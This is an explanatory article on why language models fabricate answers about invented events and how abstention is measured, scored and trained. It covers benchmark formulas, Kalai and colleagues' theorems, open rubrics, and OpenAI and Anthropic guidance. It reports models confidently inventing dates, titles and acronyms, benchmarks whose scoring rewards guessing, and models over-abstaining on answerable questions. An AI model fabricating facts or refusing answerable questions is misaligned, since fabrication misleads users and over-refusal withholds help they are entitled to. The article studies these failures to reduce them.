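# How language models check what they know before answering, and why invented names and events get through

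## What abstention is and where a check can happen

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts. A model can't answer some of their questions, either because the fact never appeared in its training text or because the person, event or paper in the question doesn't exist. Developers train models to reply "I don't know" in such cases, which researchers call abstention, and some products also search the web or check a draft against sources. Even so, a model sometimes gives an invented name, date or citation in the same even tone it uses for correct answers.

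### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next. No step in this process looks up a fact. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" and that their output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. Because each token depends on the text before it, once a reply has opened with "The strike began in", nearly all the probability is on months and years, and the model is unlikely to finish the sentence by admitting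 it doesn't know.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model learns grammar, style and many facts through this same process. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model has only fluent text to imitate.

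A pretrained model continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then have it generate its own replies and reward the better ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the result. Models learn to answer "I don't know" mostly during post-training. They generate this reply as they do any other, when training has made it likely.

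A chat model usually has no separate module that compares its sentences with a store of known facts. Most of what looks like a check is learned behaviour, and the same weights can produce either a wrong date or an admission that the model doesn't know the date. Companies can add separate components around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat interface. Whether a given reply went through any added check depends on the product and its settings.

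### The basic terms

A fabrication is a specific, plausible statement, given as fact, that is false or concerns something that does not exist. The common word is hallucination, but researchers disagree on what it covers. OpenAI uses it for any plausible but false statement. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, compares a statement with the training text and user input the model had access to. For example, if a model's training text ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is outdated and wrong, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training text. This disagreement hardly matters for invented things. If a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that Bang and colleagues made up, and the model praises its unique collection of novels, the statement is false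 and nothing in the training text supports it.

Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know the answer or because the question has none. Besides "I don't know", *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts replies that express uncertainty or point out what makes the question unanswerable. In one of its examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "partial abstention" for a reply that says the model does not know and then guesses anyway.

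A safety refusal looks similar to an abstention, but the model declines because answering could do harm. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that refuses a dangerous request, which may be capable of complying, from one that abstains because it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Wen and colleagues' survey of the field, however, counts refusals over harm as abstention, so published abstention figures may include replies unrelated to missing knowledge.

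A model over-abstains when it declines a question it could have answered correctly, which is the opposite failure to fabrication. In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declined 83% of the questions that Bang and colleagues drew from Wikipedia pages.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence in each, about seventy are right. The confidence can be stated in words or computed from the model's probabilities. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

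A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. "When did X take place?" assumes that X took place, while "Does X exist?" doesn't assume that X exists. Jung and Gonen (2026) used both kinds of question in *PhantomBench*, a test built from non-existent terms and names. They found that models that often deny an invented thing's existence when asked directly will still explain what it means.

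### Four points where a check can act

Jung and Gonen invented event names, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining pieces of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A miners' strike may still have happened at some Dock Hill, but a model that gives its date is very unlikely to have read that date anywhere.

Suppose a user asks: "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike begin?" A check can act at four points:

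1. inside the network, before the first word of the reply;
2. in written reasoning, if the model produces any before answering;
3. after drafting, by comparing several answers;
4. outside the model, through a search or a separate verifier.

**Inside the network.** As the model reads the question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which affect the first word of the reply. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations at the question's last token in a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They paired questions about real things with near-identical questions about fictional ones (who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, who wrote *Starlight Reverie*) and took the average difference in activations. Adding that difference at some of the middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the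 model abstain less, so these activations can affect whether the model abstains. This could lead the model to abstain on the Dock Hill question only if the activations differed from those for a real strike and training had linked that difference to an opening like "I'm not aware of". The first condition seems doubtful, because miners' strikes are a familiar subject in historical writing and Dock Hill sounds like many real places.

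A check can happen in the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models now write before the final answer. Models continue from what they have already written, so a doubt written early can affect what follows. In the Dock Hill example, the model would first have to consider whether the strike happened at all, even though the question's wording encourages it to go straight to narrowing down the decade. The final answer would then have to reflect that doubt, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that some reasoning models expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and still gave a definite answer.

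**After drafting.** Because models choose tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's PhD dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. A developer can use this variation as a check. Suppose the software runs the Dock Hill question five times and gets 1912, 1984, 1926, 1921 and 1984. If at least four of the five must agree, the user sees "I don't know" instead of a date. But a developer has to build that comparison and run the model five times per question, and the check catches an invented answer only if the drafts disagree. Britain's best-known miners' strike began in 1984, and if that association is strong enough, all five runs may return 1984. The user would then see a date for an event that never happened. Wen and colleagues also describe a variant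 that takes less computation, in which the developer shows the model its own answer, usually in a fresh conversation, and asks whether it is certain.

**Outside the model.** A system with web access can search for the strike, but the model or the software around it has to start the search, and a question that looks easy may not trigger one. The search will find no page about a Dock Hill strike, though it will very likely find pages about other miners' strikes. The model then has to treat the lack of a matching page as a reason to doubt that the strike happened, and not take a date from the closest match. A verifier checks the answer after it is drafted. It is a separate program, often a second language model, that takes the drafted sentence "The strike began in March 1984", looks for a source that supports it, and holds the sentence back if it finds none.

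Any one of these could stop the false date. But if the model replies quickly, with no written reasoning, only one draft and no search, the answer depends entirely on what happened inside the network as the model read the question.

### Counting abstentions

To measure any of this, researchers need questions that call for abstention and questions that do not. Itai and colleagues define two rates:

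- **Abstention rate** = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains ÷ all unanswerable questions.
- **Over-abstention rate** = answerable questions on which the model abstains ÷ all answerable questions.

A good model has a high abstention rate and a low over-abstention rate. A hypothetical test of three models might have 100 unanswerable questions about invented events and 100 answerable questions about real ones.

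| Imaginary model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Abstention rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Never abstains | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | 70 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 70% | 12% |

A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on abstention rate but is useless. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, also notes that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Jung and Gonen found a milder version of this problem in practice. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a good score on invented names may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

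The over-abstention rate also has a weakness. A question counts as answerable if an answer exists, even if the model doesn't know it. If the mixed model would have got five of its twelve declined questions wrong, it was right to abstain on those five, but the rate still counts them against it.

Authors also define "abstention rate" differently. Wen and colleagues and OpenAI both use it for the share of *all* questions on which a model abstains. By that definition the mixed model scores 82 out of 200, or 41%, which doesn't measure whether it abstained on the right questions.

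"Hallucination rate" is worse, because different tests divide by different things. Suppose the mixed model attempts 88 of the answerable questions and gets 75 right and 13 wrong. On the unanswerable ones it makes up 30 answers. Its hallucination rate could then be any of the following:

- **13%**, if wrong answers are a share of all 100 answerable questions. OpenAI reports errors this way for SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions.
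- **15%**, if they are a share of the 88 questions attempted. Bang and colleagues do this for their short Wikipedia questions, and *KGHaluBench* (2026), another hallucination test, also takes abstentions out of the denominator for one of its two rates.
- **52%**, if they are a share of the 25 answerable questions the model did not get right (13 wrong, 12 declined). This is the formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall.
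- **30%**, if the test contains only the invented events and any answer counts as a hallucination, as in Jung and Gonen's test.

Each of these formulas is valid. Artificial Analysis' formula, for instance, isolates what a model does when it lacks the right answer, which is close to what someone worried about fabrication wants to know. But a reader who compares 52% from one test with 15% from another could think the figures describe two very different models when they describe the same one.

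Longer answers add a further choice because one reply may contain many claims. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims made by the older model o3 were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The responses averaged nearly eight correct claims each, so a response could be mostly correct and still contain an error.

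## Why training produces plausible guesses and test scores preserve them

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to introduce a two-part explanation. Pretraining pushes a model towards plausible guesses about facts it could not have learned, even if all its training text is true. Post-training could remove those guesses, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher.

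The article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Kalai and Vempala proved the earliest version of the first part of its argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their theorem covered only text that a model generates without a question, and it didn't allow "I don't know" as a reply. OpenAI's 2025 preprint added questions, "I don't know" replies, and the argument about test scores. The *Nature* article added an experiment.

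### From judging statements to writing them

A model that writes only true statements must avoid writing false ones, so writing truthfully should be at least as hard as recognising a true statement. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality that sets a minimum rate at which a pretrained model will write false statements of some kind if they are hard to tell from true ones.

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as every statement of the form "X's birthday is 3 May". Some are valid (the set V) and the rest are errors (the set E). Let p be the distribution that the training text comes from, and p̂ the pretrained model's distribution. The analysis assumes that p contains no errors, to show that a model would fabricate even after training on perfectly accurate text. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ puts on E, which is the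 chance that a text the model generates is false.

Now imagine a quiz in which half the items come from p and the other half are random picks from E. For each item the question is "Is this valid?" Nobody has to put this question to the model, because its probabilities already imply an answer. Count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and count it as an error otherwise. The share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv (short for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 of the article holds for any model:

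> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

So the model's error rate is at least twice its quiz error rate, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. The second, δ, measures calibration using the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between those texts' share of the model's own output and their share of the training text.

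Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, the model hasn't learned it, and "I don't know" isn't an option. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The rule therefore marks every date as an error, which is wrong for the half of the quiz that uses the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date gets a probability above the cut-off, so the model and the training text cannot differ on such dates, and δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

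The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the rule marks a false statement as valid, the model gave that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the quiz error rate. If the rule marks true statements as errors, some share of the training text lies below the cut-off. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output there. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. False statements make up the rest.

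A model that can't tell true statements from false ones can still make no errors, but only if it is badly calibrated, in the sense that δ is large. Suppose the training text gives the birthday nine times out of ten and "I don't know" the tenth time, and a model always replies "I don't know". It makes no errors. But all of its output lies above the cut-off, while only 10% of the training text does, so δ is 0.9 and the bound drops below zero.

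Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the pretraining loss (the quantity that training reduces) when all the probabilities above the cut-off are scaled up or down together by a small factor. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with δ near zero. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The theorem requires less than the calibration tested there, because δ measures calibration only at a single cut-off, not across the whole confidence scale.

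### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model rarely misspells a word because it can learn spelling patterns from examples, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't read, since birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and for these they replace the quiz error rate with a quantity one could in principle count in the training text.

A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. It estimates how much is missing from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species.

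If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are singletons, then by the same logic about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern someone whose birthday the model has never read. The model learns nothing about these missing dates from training, so the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the right date as if it were chosen after training. Whichever dates the rule has marked as valid, it gets half of those quiz items wrong on average. That contributes 10% to the quiz error rate, and Theorem 1 doubles it to 20%.

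The full result, Theorem 3, holds with at least 99% probability:

> err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the term with √N accounts for chance in which examples the training text includes. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million training examples, the two corrections subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time. The paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate, with these numbers, would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

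The model in the paper's construction memorises every date it reads, even after a single mention, and errs only on dates it never read. The errors therefore don't have to fall on the people whose birthdays appear once. Those singletons are counted only to estimate how many dates the model never read. The 20% is also a share of mentions, not of people. If 1,000 mentions consist of 200 singletons and 800 mentions of 50 celebrities, 80% of the people are singletons but the singleton rate is 20%.

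Kalai and colleagues find that adding "I don't know" to the training text would not resolve most of the problem. On a question it has never seen answered, their constructed model abstains as often as the training text does on that question and guesses the rest of the time. If the text responds to a question about a date with "I don't know" one time in ten, the model abstains one time in ten and gives a random date the other nine. It has learned how common abstentions are without learning to abstain whenever it lacks the answer.

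### Why the theory struggles with invented references

Country capitals fit the theory well. They appear repeatedly in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references to books and papers are harder to explain. They have been among the best-known fabrications, yet few papers should be singletons, because a published paper turns up on its author's web page and CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala had already noticed this puzzle in their first version, which mentioned lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases.

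One proposed explanation is that the model fits these facts badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be to blame, since a model's weights have to encode many other things besides article titles. Theorem 1 still applies, because it holds whatever the cause of the high quiz error rate. An extreme example is an old-fashioned model that sees only the last two words. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If each opening is equally likely and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

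This explanation is plausible but much weaker than the one for birthdays. The singleton rate gives a number before anyone looks at the model's answers. "Poor fit" gives no number unless someone measures how well the best available model could separate real titles from invented ones, and the paper does not include that measurement for references. Poor fit also doesn't explain why the model produces a title at all when it has stored none.

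The Dock Hill miners' strike is an even harder case. In Theorem 3, every question has exactly one correct answer besides "I don't know", and test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. A question about an invented strike has no correct date, and the training text probably contains nothing close enough to count as the same question. Kalai and Vempala treat such prompts as a separate cause of fabrication. Their example is "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no factual continuation. Kalai and colleagues say only that error rates may be higher when questions differ from those in training. The theorem helps explain why a pretrained model supplies a specific date when it has learned none, but it doesn't give an error rate for questions about events that never happened.

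### Testing the theorem

Theorem 1 assumes very little beyond error-free training text. Real text contains errors, and the authors expect these to increase the model's own errors, since models also repeat falsehoods they have read. The singleton result needs stronger assumptions: the correct answer to each question is random, every candidate is equally likely, and one answer reveals nothing about another. Birthdays nearly meet these assumptions, but strikes cluster in particular decades and industries, so a guess at a strike's date can do better than chance.

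Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to the 2023 theorem in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model could then almost never produce a new truth. They instead allow for a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted exact matches with results newer than the models' knowledge. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries, so the same gaps in the text that lead to fabrications also leave room for correct guesses. If each candidate on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model would average one fabrication for every discovery.

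The 2023 theorem also defines a fact oddly, as anything that the source of the training documents contains. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The *Nature* version avoids this because its set of errors can be limited to false statements.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models. ("Monofact" is the 2023 term for a fact that appears once.) They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction agrees with the theorem. The slope is half what the monofact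 rate alone would give, but the theorem also subtracts miscalibration, which rose at the same time.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some of the examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut fabrications by roughly 40% and left accuracy about where it had been before. This fits the formula, which subtracts δ. But GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. Late repetition made it worse. The exact relationship also varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data, so the formula can't reliably predict a particular chatbot's error rate. The study's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem it tests.

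The largest restriction on these bounds is that they apply only to models that are still calibrated the way pretraining leaves them, and post-training can change that. OpenAI's preprint describes a program that would never fabricate, because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". A speaker presenting the paper said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem therefore explains how models come to guess, but why they still guess after post-training needs a separate explanation.

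### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Suppose a test includes this question and gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is the better policy if the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

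The alternative is to charge for mistakes. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

> q − L(1 − q)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when q is greater than

> t = L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. The table shows what it means for a model that is 70% likely to be right.

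| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering at 70% | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

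Some national exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does, and the American SAT once did. To see how common such penalties are in AI, Kalai and colleagues picked ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix works; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

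The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one with made-up facts.

The survey shows that right-or-wrong grading was the norm on prominent leaderboards, but some of the ten tests have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas. Other tests do reward abstention, including some in HELM, the large collection behind one of the four leaderboards. Grading practice has also started to change. The *Nature* article cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point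 for each wrong answer.

OpenAI's own models show how much the ordinary score can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
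| GPT-5-mini | Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it guessed on a further 62% or so of the questions, its accuracy rose by only 6 points, so roughly nine in ten of those extra guesses were wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) likewise found that a model trained to abstain kept its accuracy when forced to answer, scoring 20.2% before the training and 20.6% after on one set of factual questions.

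### Telling the model how the test is scored

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the model isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer, so it can't tell whether to give an answer it is only 60% sure of. A cautious model will then do better on some tests and a bold one on others, for reasons that have little to do with what they know. When the prompt includes the rule, the same model can guess if wrong answers aren't penalized and hold back if the penalty is high.

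They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple method for reducing fabrications in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Each cell in the table shows the model's score without the check, then its score with it.

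| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | L = 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

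The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. GPT-5's falls from 0.49 to 0.42. The second column uses a penalty of 1, so the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Comparing the two columns shows that GPT-5 must have been wrong on about 44% of the questions without the check and about 14% with it. The check reduced its errors by about 30 points and its accuracy by 7, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would have moved it down.

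When the rule is in the prompt, the check raises every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. But stating the rule matters less here than the paper's summary might suggest. At a penalty of 1, the check helps even when the rule is unstated, because the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive to guess. In the no-penalty column with the rule stated, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, since abstaining is pointless when wrong answers lose no points. The small gains in that column come from the second attempt and don't show that abstaining helps.

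Without any check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In all but one case, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models responded to the stated penalties, but they were too confident and didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made it worth answering only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

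The experiment used default settings and didn't equalise cost, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. It is better evidence of which scoring rules favour the check, because it compares each model with itself on the same questions.

### How far scoring explains the guessing

The arithmetic of guessing is beyond dispute, and the experiment shows that ordinary accuracy can penalise a method that removes most of a model's errors. It is less certain that this is the main reason deployed models still fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise test scores throughout development, when they choose data, designs and training methods. That seems likely, but the experiment scores only finished models. It does not test whether models trained or selected under scoring that penalises errors fabricate less often than those trained or selected under ordinary scoring.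 OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is also some evidence against a strong version of the claim, since the model scores below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

SimpleQA is also limited as evidence about invented things because its questions all have answers. On such a test, saying that an event never happened is always wrong, so a model does best by accepting the question's premise. Penalizing wrong answers would encourage the model to abstain when it is unsure of a strike's date, but would do less to encourage it to doubt that the strike happened, unless the test also included strikes that never happened.

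The paper concedes that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who asks when the Dock Hill strike began won't add that a wrong date is three times as bad as a right one is good. The right threshold also depends on the subject, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. The model therefore has to estimate the stakes or use whatever threshold it acquired in training.

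## How models are trained to say "I don't know"

A model learns when to answer and when to abstain mostly in post-training, so developers have to decide when it should abstain and find examples or rewards that teach it to. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both publish documents describing how their models should behave, including when the models are unsure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

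The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier change, from August 2026, is more relevant to invented events. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A question about when the Dock Hill miners' strike began rests on such a premise. The change also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

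An older version, which OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year, ranks five possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

By this ranking, "I think the strike began in 1984" is worse than "I don't know" if the date is wrong, even with the hedge. But the ranking doesn't favour always saying "I don't know", because a hedged right answer is better than no answer. For one hard mathematics problem, OpenAI counts both a confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" as violations. A model that lacks confidence should look for more information with a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should also leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need.

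Two of the document's examples involve MD5 hashes, which are strings of 32 characters that a standard formula computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it, and OpenAI wants the model to give it. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, and OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute the hash. Because the two questions differ by only one ordinary English word, the model needs some indication of whether it has stored the answer to treat them differently.

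The October 2026 revision reworded and moved much of the text. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". The older ranking is therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, lists calibration among the parts of honesty covered in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

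Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not rank outcomes. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, partly because training a model on a narrow behaviour can change its behaviour more broadly. For example, they suggest that a model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics might learn to prioritise protecting itself over helping the person. Similarly, training that rewards "I don't know" too freely could make a model evasive in general without making it any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

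Models can fall short of the targets in both documents. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star", and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. A model also can't learn from either document which facts it has stored. Those facts differ between models, so developers have to test each model before they can write suitable training examples for it.

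### Testing what a model knows

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on questions paired with the answers they want. To teach abstention, they can proceed as follows:

1. Take a question with a known answer, for example from a trivia collection.
2. Have the model answer it several times.
3. Count how many of the answers are right.
4. Label the question "known" if the count reaches some cut-off, and "unknown" otherwise.
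5. Pair each known question with its correct answer and each unknown question with "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

In *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared the model's single answer to each question with the correct one, then trained the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after its answers. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question. In their main version, they labelled a question known only if all ten were right.

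The cut-off greatly affects how often a question would be labelled "known". The table shows this for two cut-offs, assuming the ten attempts are independent.

| Model's chance of being right on each attempt | Labelled known if all ten are right | Labelled known if at least five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 30% | Under 0.001% | 15% |

Under the strict cut-off, about two-thirds of the questions that the model gets right nine times out of ten are labelled "I don't know" in training, so it learns to abstain too often. The looser cut-off avoids this, but it often teaches the model to answer questions that it gets right no more than half the time. The cut-off works much like the correctness threshold in scoring a test.

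Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta, to decline questions it didn't know the answer to. Their best version correctly answered a question it knew or declined one it didn't on up to 79% of test questions. Supervised fine-tuning alone made the model decline some questions it could have answered. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced this problem.

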